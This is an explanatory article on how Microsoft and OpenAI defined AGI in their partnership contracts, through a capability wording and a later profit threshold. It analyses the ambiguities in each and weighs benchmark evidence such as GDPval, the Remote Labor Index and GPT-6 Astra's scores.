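# How AI companies have defined AGI in private and in contracts

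## Why an AI contract would mention AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system with broadly human-level or better ability, but researchers have no agreed test for it. Even so, the multibillion-dollar partnership between Microsoft and OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, included terms, known as "the AGI clause", that would change Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI reached AGI. The companies signed the partnership in July 2019, rewrote the terms more than once, and dropped AGI as a condition in April 2026.

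Lawyers normally leave undefinable words out of contracts, but "AGI" was included in this one because of the kind of organisation OpenAI was in 2019.

### OpenAI before the deal

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit funded by donations. Its founders wrote in the articles of incorporation that its purpose was to ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity", and that it did not exist for anyone's private gain. The articles and early tax returns later became court exhibits. The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026) gives OpenAI's revenue as about $13 million in 2016, when it had 52 employees, and about $33 million in 2017, when it had 99.

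That was far too little. OpenAI suspected that the way to AGI was to train its systems on ever more data, which takes more and more computers. In 2017 it asked Microsoft for 10,000 servers with Nvidia's newest chips, to train a system that could beat the best human players at the video game Dota 2. A Microsoft cloud executive told chief executive Satya Nadella that the cost made the idea a "non-starter", according to GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site that reviewed more than 200 court documents. In December 2018 Elon Musk, OpenAI's co-founder and biggest early donor, wrote to its future chief executive Sam Altman that even several hundred million dollars would not be enough and that OpenAI needed billions a year.

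Because a nonprofit cannot sell shares, OpenAI created a "capped-profit" company beneath its nonprofit, which it announced in the March 2019 post *OpenAI LP* (OpenAI, 2019). Investors and employees could hold stakes in the company, but each holder's return was capped at a limit agreed in advance, and everything above the limit went to the nonprofit. For the first round of investors, the limit was 100 times their investment. If a $10 million stake earned $5 billion, for example, the investor would receive $1 billion and the nonprofit would receive the other $4 billion. OpenAI expected to set lower multiples in later rounds.

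The nonprofit's board controlled the company. Only a minority of directors could have a financial stake in it, and only directors without a stake could vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. Investors had to sign papers accepting that the mission came before their returns. A draft term sheet that Altman emailed to Musk in August 2018 advised investors to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation", because nobody could know what role money would play after AGI.

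AGI appeared in OpenAI's investor paperwork before Microsoft invested. The profit cap was close to an AGI provision, since it would matter only if OpenAI became enormously valuable, which OpenAI expected to happen through AGI.

### What Microsoft supplied and what it received

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019, with an option to invest a second billion. OpenAI (2019) announced on July 22 that Microsoft would also become its exclusive cloud provider. The two companies agreed to build supercomputers together on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Microsoft invested again in 2021 and 2023. Musk's lawyer told a jury in 2026 that the total was $13 billion, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*.

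In return, Microsoft got a commercial licence to OpenAI's technology and a stake in the capped-profit company. OpenAI also paid Azure for computing, so part of the investment could return to Microsoft. Greg Brockman, then OpenAI's chairman, called the stake "significant but not majority" in an email quoted in *How OpenAI, Founded to Keep Powerful A.I. Out of Corporate Hands* (Kahn, 2019). OpenAI would not disclose the cap on Microsoft's returns. The later deal also included revenue sharing. OpenAI paid Microsoft 20 percent of its revenue, according to the news article *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*, and Microsoft paid OpenAI a share of its own revenue until April 2026, according to AP's *Microsoft cuts OpenAI revenue share in a fresh step* (2026).

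Microsoft seems to have cared least about the capped return. That July, its finance chief, Amy Hood, wrote to Nadella that the cap was "larger than 90% of public companies" and hardly a constraint. She added that if OpenAI succeeded, the larger gain would come from Azure.

Major changes to OpenAI's structure also needed the approval of limited partners (the outside investors) who had contributed a majority of the money, a right that got little attention in 2019. Microsoft had contributed 85 percent, which gave it an effective veto. When OpenAI wanted to turn its capped-profit company into a more conventional one in 2025, it needed Microsoft's consent, and the resulting agreement also rewrote the AGI terms.

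### What the clause was for

OpenAI said it was licensing its technology to raise money. Brockman, who wrote the July 2019 post, explained that the obvious way to cover the cost of computing was to build a product, but that this would change OpenAI's focus. OpenAI would instead license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" and let Microsoft take the lead in selling them. He told Kahn that the licences were meant to fund the work on AGI, and that OpenAI would refuse any licence that conflicted with its mission.

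Brockman did not explain in the post why the licence should stop at AGI. OpenAI was more explicit later, on a web page about its governance. Fortune (2024) quoted the page as saying that the board "determines when we've attained AGI" and that the agreements with Microsoft "only apply to pre-AGI technology". VentureBeat also quoted its statement that AGI would be excluded from both Microsoft's licences to OpenAI's intellectual property (IP) and the other commercial terms. The news site The Decoder, summarising a Financial Times report, said the purpose was to keep a potentially powerful technology out of commercial use.

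Hood's email suggests why the profit cap wasn't enough. The cap limited what Microsoft could earn on its stake in OpenAI, but not what it could earn by selling OpenAI's technology to its own customers. With a licence that covered AGI, Microsoft could have reached its cap, handed the excess to the nonprofit and kept selling AGI through Azure for as long as the licence ran. On paper, the AGI clause prevented this.

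Microsoft's reasons for accepting are harder to document. The executives' emails from 2018 and 2019 that GeekWire quotes are about Google, cost and Azure, so the reasons have to be inferred. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's technology chief, wrote in June 2019 that he had become "very, very worried" on seeing how far ahead Google was in training models, and Nadella forwarded the email to Hood to explain why he wanted the deal. *Microsoft Exec Backed OpenAI Deal Amid Concerns, Jury Told* (Atkins, 2026) reports that Scott told a jury much the same seven years later. This evidence suggests that Microsoft wanted the models OpenAI would produce in the next few years, and the licence covered those.

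Microsoft probably thought it was giving up little by signing away AGI, which looked remote. Harry Shum, who ran its AI research, had visited OpenAI and reported in early 2018 that he could see no "immediate breakthrough in AGI". Nadella was still dismissive in February 2025, when he said on a podcast that for a company to claim an AGI milestone was "nonsensical benchmark hacking". The Decoder reported the remark alongside the deals that depended on such a milestone. Microsoft's bargain would get worse as AGI became more likely, because the company stood to lose its licence just when the technology was worth most.

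### The parts of an AGI clause

Contracts that depend on a future event are common. A large drug company buying a small one will often promise an extra payment if the small firm's drug wins approval. Four things make such a promise workable, and any AGI clause needs them as well:

- a definition of the event (approval of a named drug for a named disease);
- a decider, who rules on whether it has happened (the drug regulator);
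- evidence for the decider to go on (the results of clinical trials);
- a consequence (the extra payment).

The drug contract works because the body that decides has no stake in the payment and publishes its decisions. Before 2023, OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft defined AGI broadly, as AI that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. The board of OpenAI's own nonprofit would decide whether AGI had been reached. Microsoft had the right to a seat on that board but, according to Brockman, had not used it by July 2019. In the sentences that Fortune and VentureBeat quoted, OpenAI named no test or outside review for making that decision. The only fairly clear part was the consequence, that AGI would fall outside Microsoft's licence.

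The parties can change one part and leave the others alone, and over the next seven years they did.

### The agreements in order

- July 22, 2019: Microsoft invests $1 billion and becomes exclusive cloud provider and preferred partner for selling "pre-AGI" technology.
- January 23, 2023: the companies extend the partnership with a multibillion-dollar investment; an agreement from that year reportedly tied AGI to about $100 billion in profits.
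- October 28, 2025: under a new agreement, which OpenAI (2025) summarised, an independent expert panel must verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI.
- February 27, 2026: in a joint statement published by OpenAI (2026), the companies affirm that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for deciding on it have not changed.
- April 27, 2026: in an amended agreement, which OpenAI (2026) announced, OpenAI's payments to Microsoft become "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" and Microsoft's licence becomes non-exclusive.

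### How anyone knows the terms

The firmest evidence comes from Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Altman, Brockman and Microsoft, which alleged that OpenAI had betrayed its nonprofit mission. The case made internal papers public, and the trial exhibits included the 36-page contract from 2019. *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (Field, 2026) quotes the contract's definition of AGI, which closely follows the one in the OpenAI Charter, the statement of principles that OpenAI published in 2018.

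The signed text is the best evidence of what two companies agreed, and emails written at the time are good evidence of what executives were thinking. But the 2019 contract doesn't establish what the companies signed in 2023 or 2025. GeekWire also warned that the documents behind its account are a partial record, which Musk's side selected to support his claims, with some passages blacked out. The trial didn't settle what the AGI terms meant. AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that the case ended on May 18, 2026 because Musk had sued too late.

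Company announcements are reliable about the terms they list, because shareholders can sue Microsoft over misleading statements and OpenAI would gain little by misdescribing a contract that its partner can read. But the announcements leave things out. In its press release, Microsoft (2019) described itself as preferred partner for "new AI technologies", without the "pre-AGI" limit that OpenAI announced the same day. The two companies closed an investment of up to $2 billion in March 2021 and did not disclose it until January 2023. When OpenAI (2023) announced an extension that month, it wrote about supercomputers, safety and the profit cap but gave no test for AGI. Even in their joint statement of February 2026, which was meant to reassure, the companies declared the definition unchanged without including it.

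Announcements can also disappear. OpenAI has since rewritten its governance page, and the current version, *Our structure*, no longer includes the sentences about the board and "pre-AGI technology". They can still be found in press coverage that quoted them.

The profit test is known from a leak, which The Information, a technology news outlet, reported in December 2024. The leaked documents, which OpenAI had given to its investors, are probably careful about what investors can earn, since a mistake there could lead to a lawsuit, but they are OpenAI's description of the contract, not its text. The report is also behind a paywall, so most people know it through second-hand accounts, which disagree. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, by the programmer and blogger Willison (2026), reproduces a passage in which the only test is whether the system can generate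 the profits. In The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*, the system must also meet the older requirement of outperforming humans. A system that made very large profits in one narrow line of business might pass the first version of the test but would fail the second.

Unnamed sources deserve the least weight. One told The Information that Microsoft would have access to any technology OpenAI developed by 2030, which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's public position that the licence excluded AGI. The companies may have already changed the terms, or the source may have been repeating one side's interpretation of them. Unnamed sources also told the Financial Times that Microsoft should keep its access even after AGI, but they spoke while the two companies were negotiating new terms and both had an interest in what newspapers printed.

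## AGI defined by what a system can do

### The wording of the 2019 contract

The 2019 definition of AGI is the only one OpenAI and Microsoft have used whose contract wording is public. According to *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed*, the contract defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work".

This wording is nearly the same as that of OpenAI's Charter, but the Charter refers to "highly autonomous systems" and the contract to a single "system". That difference could matter in a dispute. If a few dozen OpenAI models each beat people at a different kind of work, such as legal drafting, bookkeeping or chip design, and together covered most paid work, OpenAI could say it had built AGI in the Charter's sense. Microsoft could answer that no single system met the contract's definition, and OpenAI could reply that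 a product that passes each request to the right model is one system. Many contracts prevent such disputes with a standard clause saying that the singular includes the plural. The published quotation contains only the definition, and the 36-page contract may well qualify it elsewhere.

Brookings' *How close are we to AI that surpasses human intelligence* notes that no definition of AGI is formally recognised and lists several. One, by the journalist Hal Hodson, counts a program as AGI if it performs intellectual tasks as well as a human, so it need not outperform people or do manual work. A 1997 definition quoted by the AI evaluation organisation METR is closer to OpenAI's but stricter, since it covers "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need human intelligence. OpenAI has also defined AGI more loosely, on its web page *Our vision for the future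 of AGI*, as systems "generally smarter than humans", with no mention of work.

Work is a better basis than intelligence for defining AGI in a contract because it is easier to measure. Employers pay for work by the hour and governments collect statistics on it, whereas nobody sells intelligence by the unit. An economist could therefore try to measure whether a system meets the 2019 definition, but would first have to decide what nearly every phrase in it means.

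### "Highly autonomous"

Autonomy has no standard unit. A system might work alone for an hour, for a week, or for as long as an employee stays in a job. Supervision is just as hard to define. A system might prepare a company's monthly accounts for an accountant to check before signing. Most people would call the system highly autonomous if the check takes ten minutes, but it is a tool that the accountant uses if the check takes two days.

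Human staff also spend a good part of their time working out what the job is. They track down missing figures, ask clients what they really want, and notice when earlier instructions no longer make sense. A system that needs a complete brief before it can start leaves that work to a person, even if it needs no help afterwards.

Rules can also limit how autonomously a system is used. A hospital might require a doctor to approve every diagnosis by a system that no longer needs the doctor. That system is autonomous if judged by its ability, but not if judged by how the hospital uses it.

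### "Outperforms humans"

Performance can mean quality, speed or cost, and a system that does better on one often does worse on another. For example, a translator might charge $600, take two days and make two mistakes, while a system charges 50 cents, takes two minutes and makes five. The system would outperform the translator on a restaurant menu, but not on a patent application, where one wrong word can lose the case. A definition that counts only quality would rank the translator higher even for the menu, though almost every restaurant would choose the system.

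The present tense of "outperforms" is also ambiguous. It could mean that the system is already doing the work better somewhere in the economy, in which case OpenAI could delay meeting the definition by not selling the system. It could also mean only that the system is able to do the work better, which somebody would have to test.

The "humans" in the quoted definition should sensibly be people who do the job for a living. The average adult can't remove an appendix or fly an airliner, so beating the average adult at those jobs proves very little. That still leaves a choice between the typical practitioner and the best. For this reason, Google DeepMind's 2023 scale for AGI has five levels, unlike the quoted definition. METR describes a system at the lowest level, "Emerging", as only matching unskilled humans at non-physical tasks.

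It is also unclear what tools the humans may use. A lawyer in 2026 probably has a capable AI model, which a lawyer in 2019 did not. A new system might easily beat a lawyer working without AI but still lose to one using last year's model.

### "Most"

"Most" presumably means more than half, but the share could be measured by wages or by number of workers. Suppose an economy has 100 workers who earn $5 million a year between them. Thirty do office work and earn $2.6 million. The other seventy cook, build, clean, drive and nurse for the remaining $2.4 million. A system that outperforms people at all of the office work and nothing else would cover 52 percent of the work measured by wages, but only 30 percent measured by number of workers.

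| What "most" counts | Office work's share | Does the system pass? |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 30% | No |
| Hours, if everyone works the same week | 30% | No |
| Wages | 52% | Yes |
| Wages, after office pay falls by 8% | 49.9% | No |

The system counts as AGI if work is measured by wages, but falls far short if it is measured by the number of jobs. Microsoft's licence would not have covered AGI, so OpenAI would have had reason to argue for measuring by wages, and Microsoft for measuring by jobs.

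Counting tasks gives a different result from counting jobs, because most jobs mix several kinds of task. A system that can do 70 percent of the tasks in every job but can't finish any job alone would pass a test based on tasks and score zero on one based on jobs.

The table includes the last row because the system would change the wages used to judge it. Once employers can buy office work cheaply, they will probably pay office workers less. A fall of only 8 percent would bring total office wages down to $2.392 million, just under the $2.4 million that everyone else earns. The system would therefore qualify at release but stop qualifying a few months later, even though it had not become less capable.

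### "Economically valuable work"

The same effect makes it important which year's work the parties count. In 1800 most American workers farmed. A combine harvester harvests wheat better than any of them, yet nobody thinks that machines took over most valuable work when the combine arrived, because by then people had moved to other jobs. If the parties count the work that existed in 2019, AI will get closer to meeting the definition as it improves. If they count the work that people are paid for at the time of the decision, the definition becomes harder to meet as AI advances, since people will tend to move into whatever machines do badly. A very capable system could then fall short of "most" for a long time.

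Whether physical work counts makes the largest difference to whether a system qualifies. If it does count, a system without a robot body can pass only if the measure gives physical work less than half the weight. The choice of country also matters, because farming employs about a quarter of the world's workers but very few Americans. Wage statistics also leave out valuable unpaid work, such as looking after one's own children.

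### Two attempts to measure paid work

In October 2025, two groups of researchers published tests built from work that people had been paid to do. Both groups had to make many of the choices that a tribunal interpreting the contract would face, though that was not their aim.

In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) describe a test they built at OpenAI. They started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5 percent of US gross domestic product. In each sector, they looked for the five mainly digital occupations with the highest total earnings. They counted an occupation as mainly digital if at least 60 percent of its tasks were digital, weighted by factors such as importance and frequency. That gave them 44 occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then turned their own past work into 1,320 tasks. Each task has a request, usually some reference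 files, and a finished product such as a spreadsheet or slide deck. The average task takes an expert about seven hours, and the longest take several weeks.

For the main results, the researchers used 220 of these tasks, five from each occupation. Other experts in the same occupation compared a model's product with the human one without being told which was which, and spent over an hour on the average comparison. The blinding was imperfect because Grok sometimes referred to itself by name. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 did best, with 47.6 percent of its products rated at least as good as the expert's. It was particularly good at layout and appearance, while OpenAI's GPT-5 was better at following instructions and getting calculations right, so which model is better for a job depends partly on how much the client values appearance.

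In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) tested AI agents on freelance work. The researchers work mostly at the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and evaluations to AI developers. They collected 240 complete freelance projects, including video games, product designs, architectural work and data analysis, and bought most of them from freelancers on Upwork. The average project had taken its freelancer 28.9 hours. The AI agents received the original brief and files. Trained evaluators compared each agent's result with the freelancer's and judged whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. The best agent passed on 2.5 percent of projects.

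| Phrase in the definition | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| "Highly autonomous" | One attempt at a fully specified task | A whole project from a client's brief |
| "Outperforms" | An expert prefers the result or calls it a tie | At least as good as the original, and acceptable to a reasonable client |
| "Humans" | An experienced professional | The freelancer who did the project |
| "Most" | Share of comparisons, with equal numbers of tasks per occupation | Share of projects |
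| "Economically valuable work" | Digital tasks in 44 high-earning US occupations | Remote freelance work in 23 categories |
| Best score, October 2025 | 47.6% | 2.5% |

The two scores, published in the same month, differ by a factor of 19. The pass marks are similar, so most of the gap probably comes from the tasks. Mazeika and colleagues argue that GDPval concentrates on activities that many professions share, such as writing and searching the web, which current models do best. The projects in their Remote Labor Index take longer and involve more design, audio and video. OpenAI's lawyers would prefer GDPval, and Microsoft's would prefer the Remote Labor Index.

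Both scores slightly overstate the models' performance against the contract's definition, because they count a tie as a success and the contract says "outperforms". GDPval is also lenient about autonomy. Patwardhan and colleagues put all the necessary context in the prompt, and found that models did worse when given less of it. They left out work that depends on talking to other people, proprietary software or extensive unwritten knowledge, which is a large part of many office jobs. Their estimates of savings in time and money assumed that an expert would check each result, ask the model again if it was poor and eventually do the job by hand if necessary. The model could save time and money on those terms, but that hardly shows it is a highly autonomous system rather than a useful assistant.

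A bigger problem is how little of the economy these tests cover. Workers in the 44 occupations in GDPval earn about $3 trillion a year, while all American wages total more than $10 trillion, so even a perfect score would cover work that earns less than a third of pay. The Remote Labor Index (Mazeika et al.) covers even less. It excludes physical work, projects that require dealing with people, and work whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's position in search results. Its freelance projects also differ from permanent jobs, in which workers have to remember what the company decided months earlier.

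The Remote Labor Index counts the projects an agent completes and also adds up the dollars it would have earned from them, a measure that a contract drafter could use. The median project cost $200 and the whole collection more than $140,000, so an agent that completed only the cheapest half of the projects would score 50 percent by number and at most about 17 percent by value. The problem from the invented economy therefore also arises with real prices.

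All of these scores are from 2025, so they are a poor guide to how good AI is now. Patwardhan and colleagues found that OpenAI's models had improved on GDPval at a roughly steady rate, and the best model in their study was already within three percentage points of 50%.

### Does GPT-6 Astra qualify?

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is a better test of the definition, since its release in September 2026 led OpenAI's president to speak of an "AGI era". The AGI Society, which publishes a journal on the subject, responded in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) by comparing Astra's results with tests of general intelligence that researchers have proposed over the decades.

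Astra scored 97.6 percent on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, in which a model has to operate a computer. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles without instructions, it scored 62.7 or 99.9 percent depending on the software around the model, and it needed fewer actions than the median human on 96 percent of levels. It scored lower on some tests of practical work by AI agents, with 57.9 percent on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and 41.4 percent on AutomationBench.

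A benchmark score measures the share of selected tasks a model completes, not the share of the work that people do for a living. People who build benchmarks choose tasks that current models find difficult, so the 41.4 percent score does not rule out AGI. A high score does not establish AGI either. Very few people earn their wages by solving research problems in mathematics, so a near-perfect score on those problems would add almost nothing to the number of jobs a model could do. ARC Prize, which runs ARC-AGI-3, warns that even a model that has mastered its test may not be AGI.

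One of the older proposals in the comparison, the "employment test" that computer scientist Nils Nilsson suggested in 2005, is much closer to the contract. It measures progress by the fraction of ordinary human jobs that machines could do acceptably. It resolves two of the contract's ambiguities by counting jobs and accepting adequate work, but it would be slow to run and would need evidence from thousands of occupations. The comparison also includes the Coffee Test, usually credited to Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, in which a machine has to go into a stranger's kitchen and make coffee. AGI Society points out that researchers have not directly evaluated Astra on every ability in these proposals.

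The contract's use of the singular "system" also matters, because OpenAI would have had to choose which system it was claiming as AGI. Within days of the "AGI era" remark, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Outside experts had not yet examined it when the AGI Society wrote. According to OpenAI, a stronger internal model generated the proposed proof, and Astra formalised and verified it. The AGI Society therefore warns against crediting Astra with everything that OpenAI's models can do together.

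Whether Astra qualifies depends on how the definition is read. If "most" refers to jobs and physical work counts, Astra doesn't qualify, because it can't cook or lay bricks and the published scores are for work at a computer. If only digital work counts, and the comparison is with a competent professional on well-specified tasks, it may well qualify. Astra came more than a year after the newest models in GDPval, and on the trend that Patwardhan and colleagues found, it should be past 50 percent. There is much less evidence on whole projects, because the 2.5 percent figure is far below half and too old to extrapolate from.

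### Is the definition too vague for a contract?

Willison, who traced the clause's history, argues that an agreement that depends on knowing when AGI has arrived needs "something a little more concrete" than the Charter's wording. OpenAI has come some way towards the same view. The Verge's *OpenAI has an AGI problem* reports that Altman called the term "hugely overloaded" in October 2025. Earlier that year, as The Decoder points out, OpenAI wrote that it no longer thought of AGI as a sudden event and expected the first AGI to be "just one point" in a series of increasingly useful systems. This view of the technology is plausible, but it is awkward for a licence that ends at AGI, because a licence has to end on a particular day.

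The Charter hints that OpenAI knew a trigger would need more detail. OpenAI promised to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that came close to AGI before OpenAI did, and to help it instead. It wrote that a typical condition might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two ...", but that it would settle the specifics in separate agreements.

Lawyers can reasonably reply to this objection that commercial contracts are full of broad phrases, such as "reasonable efforts" and "good faith", which courts apply to the facts without a numerical definition. Merger agreements usually let a buyer withdraw if the target company suffers a "material adverse effect". In 2018 a Delaware judge used such a term to let the German healthcare company Fresenius abandon its purchase of Akorn, an American drugmaker whose business had collapsed. Parties often prefer a broad phrase because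 a precise one, written years in advance, may turn out to measure the wrong thing, just as a benchmark chosen in 2019 would have been useless by 2026.

A tribunal could treat the AGI definition in the same way. It could look at the rest of the contract, the drafts and what the parties wrote to each other at the time, hear testimony from economists and computer scientists, and choose the reading that fits best. Some cases would be easy. Any judge would rule that OpenAI's 2019 models were not AGI and that a system running most of the country's offices and factories by itself was.

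The high agreement among evaluators in the Remote Labor Index is only weak support for the lawyers, because nearly every project was a clear failure. The evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept the work, which is as broad a standard as any in contract law, and they agreed with one another more than 94 percent of the time. But two evaluators who each accepted 2.5 percent of projects at random would agree about 95 percent of the time. In GDPval, where the best models were close to the human experts, Patwardhan and colleagues found that human graders agreed on only 71 percent of comparisons. The two tests differ in other ways, but experts probably disagree most when a system is close to the threshold, which is also when the parties would go to court.

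The judge in the Fresenius case could also rely on earlier decisions that established what counts as a serious decline, and on company accounts that showed how far earnings had fallen. No comparable accounts exist for the share of valuable work at which a machine beats people, and there are no earlier rulings to follow. Musk's lawsuit didn't produce one, since the judge told jurors that "this isn't a technical case", The Information reported.

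The vagueness would have made the date of AGI very hard to determine, though it probably wouldn't have made the AGI clause unenforceable. On a lenient reading, OpenAI might have reached AGI in 2026. On a strict one that includes physical work, it might not do so for many years. Whether Microsoft could sell OpenAI's most valuable models in the meantime would have depended on which reading applied.

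## AGI defined by profit

In 2023, when Microsoft invested another $10 billion in OpenAI, the two companies kept the 2019 definition of AGI in their contract and added a second test based on profit. OpenAI would have "sufficient AGI" once its board determined that it had a system able to generate the maximum profits its early investors were entitled to, about $100 billion.

### What The Information reported

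The Information reported in December 2024, in a passage that Willison reproduces, that OpenAI would achieve AGI "only when" its systems had "the ability to generate" those profits. This suggests that the companies had replaced the Charter's wording with a dollar figure.

A second report followed on June 25, 2025, while the companies were arguing over whether to drop the AGI clause. According to The Decoder's summary, *Microsoft is reportedly barred from building its own AGI until 2030*, the companies had kept the 2019 clause and expanded it to include "Sufficient AGI". The system didn't have to earn the profits first. Microsoft's own maximum was $92 billion in 2023 and had risen since, and Microsoft had to approve the method of calculation. Reuters' *Microsoft and OpenAI dueling over artificial general intelligence, The Information reports* (2025) quotes the companies praising their partnership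 and saying talks were continuing. They neither confirmed nor denied the terms.

The June account is more reliable because it is more detailed and because a Microsoft memo that came out at Musk's trial in May 2026 contained the same $92 billion figure.

Many retellings misstate the test. Digital Watch's *AGI linked to profits in Microsoft and OpenAI agreement* says OpenAI will reach AGI only when its systems "generate profits exceeding $100 billion", which leaves out both the word "ability" and the older definition. Thurrott's *Microsoft, OpenAI Tied AGI Metric to Profits, Not Intelligence*, which was written without access to the original article, assumes that the figure means annual profits and concludes that the partnership will last "basically forever". Outlook Business' *Microsoft Talks Deeper Tech Collaboration as OpenAI Eyes Google, Oracle Backing* correctly lists two triggers but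 describes the second as $100 billion in cumulative profits, as if OpenAI had to earn the money.

The test's importance depended on whether OpenAI had to earn the profits or only show that it could. In late 2024, OpenAI expected its first annual profit in 2029, as The Decoder noted, and the contract ran only to 2030. OpenAI therefore had almost no chance of passing before the contract expired if it had to earn the profits first. If a credible forecast was enough, its board could in principle have declared sufficient AGI in 2025, while the company was still losing billions.

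### Where the $100 billion comes from

The $100 billion figure is the sum of the capped returns that OpenAI owed its earliest investors, not an estimate of what AGI would be worth.

Microsoft's expected return on its OpenAI investment came out on May 11, 2026, when Musk's lawyer Steven Molo questioned Satya Nadella about a January 2023 memo that Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, had written for the company's board. GeekWire reports that the memo projected a return of $92 billion on a cumulative investment of $13 billion, or about seven times the money. Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) also describes the figure as a target. Its contractual name was the "target redemption amount", according to Luciano-Adams (2026), in *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*. Nadella objected to treating the return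 as certain and told Molo he should write "'92,' or 'zero' or 'negative!'"

Smaller investors probably account for the rest. The University of Michigan invested $20 million with a target of $2 billion, a hundred times its stake, according to The Next Web's *The University of Michigan invested 20 million dollars in OpenAI*. Khosla Ventures and Reid Hoffman's foundation invested $50 million each alongside it, a Y Combinator fund invested $10 million, and the trust of Gmail creator Paul Buchheit invested $3 million. If all five had the hundredfold cap that OpenAI announced for its first round, their targets total $13.3 billion. Adding Microsoft's $92 billion gives about $105 billion.

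| Holder | Contribution | Target | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | about $13 billion | $92 billion | about 7 |
| University of Michigan | $20 million | $2 billion | 100 |
| Four other early investors | $113 million | $11.3 billion, if capped like Michigan | 100 |
| OpenAI's nonprofit | intellectual property valued at $60.8 million | $6.08 billion | 100 |
| All holders together | | $275 billion | |

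Microsoft's multiple is lower because OpenAI negotiated later caps investor by investor. The post *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"* quotes Altman saying in 2021 that the cap was in "single digits now".

The last row of the table comes from David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School who testified for Musk. He said OpenAI needed to make $275 billion under the 2023 agreement to pay everyone with a target in full. The financial columnist Matt Levine had put the total at about $272 billion, according to the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*. The $100 billion therefore can't cover all investors, though some summaries imply that it does. Much of the remainder probably belonged to later investors and to employees, whose returns OpenAI also capped (Weiss 2026, *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*).

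A system that could earn $100 billion would cover the early investors' full returns only if OpenAI paid them before other holders. If OpenAI had shared its first $100 billion among all holders in proportion to their targets, Microsoft would have received about $33 billion, roughly a third of what it was due. Under proportional sharing, the system would have to earn the full $275 billion to guarantee the early investors' returns.

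The target was also set to rise by 20 percent a year from 2025, on top of inflation, until OpenAI had paid it. Ignoring inflation, Microsoft's $92 billion would become about $110 billion after one increase and $191 billion after four. The first increase would explain why The Information described the figure as higher by June 2025.

In October 2025, OpenAI's restructuring removed the caps on Microsoft's returns, so "the maximum profits" no longer referred to anything. The companies may have written a fixed sum into the new contract or dropped the profit test. In February 2026 they said the definition of AGI was unchanged, but they could have meant unchanged since October.

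### Proving that a system could earn it

A claim that a system can generate $100 billion in profit is a forecast, and the result depends on how the forecaster adds up the money. Suppose OpenAI expects a new system to make $20 billion in profit every year for five years. The total is $100 billion, so the system seems to meet the threshold.

However, investors discount future profits, because a dollar received today can earn a return that a dollar received later cannot. At 10 percent a year, the first year's $20 billion is worth $18.2 billion now, and the fifth year's $20 billion is worth $12.4 billion. The five years together are worth about $76 billion, so the same system does not meet the definition.

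| Rule for the calculation | Value of the forecast | Target | Does the system pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add up five years of profit | $100 billion | $100 billion | Yes |
| Discount five years at 10% | $76 billion | $100 billion | No |
| Discount eight years at 10% | $107 billion | $100 billion | Yes |
| Add up five years, with the target rising 20% a year | $100 billion | $249 billion | No |

The last row assumes that the yearly increase applies to the whole target. If it applied only to the unpaid part, the system would still fail to reach the target. The first increase on $100 billion is $20 billion, which equals the system's yearly profit, so OpenAI could pay over all its profit and still owe $100 billion at the end.

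No discount rate or time limit for the test has become public. If the test has neither, almost any lasting business would eventually pass, since a product that makes $1 billion a year reaches $100 billion in a century. The method that Microsoft had to approve may have included these terms. If the companies left them for later, they would have to agree on them when billions of dollars depended on the result.

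The word "ability" is also ambiguous. Suppose a system has an even chance of making a profit of $200 billion or nothing. Its average profit is $100 billion, and it is able to make that much, but half the time the investors get nothing. Ability also depends on OpenAI's other resources. The same model might make $100 billion with enough data centres to serve every customer, but only $10 billion with the computers OpenAI owns when its board votes.

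### Crediting the profit to a system

OpenAI sells subscriptions and access to a range of models, so it would have to work out how much of its profit came from the system it was calling AGI. If last year's model would have gone on making $15 billion a year, and the new one raises this to $20 billion, OpenAI could credit the new system with the full $100 billion earned over five years, while Microsoft could credit it only with the $25 billion increase. Both methods are common in business, and the phrase "ability to generate" is compatible with either.

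Costs are no easier to divide. Running a model costs little compared with developing it, and development costs include failed experiments, salaries and earlier models that the researchers learned from. OpenAI also spends heavily on future models. In a letter to the company, Senator Elizabeth Warren cited $20 billion in annualised revenue in 2025 and a projection that OpenAI would burn through more than $140 billion from 2024 to 2029. If only a model's own running costs are counted against it, OpenAI could own a very profitable system and still lose money every year. The same system might never show a profit if the cost of developing its successors were also counted.

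OpenAI would also make the forecast itself, since it has the sales figures and knows what its next models can do. It had a strong motive to be optimistic, because passing the test would have let it sell its products through Microsoft's rivals, according to Landymore in *Nonsensical Benchmark Hacking*. Microsoft had the opposite motive.

The two sides could honestly make different forecasts. If profits start at $10 billion and grow by 25 percent a year, they total $82 billion after five years, but if they grow by 45 percent a year, they total $120 billion. Forecasters could easily disagree by that much about a product that went on sale last month. Microsoft's approval of the method would not have solved this problem, because two people can use the same formula with different growth rates.

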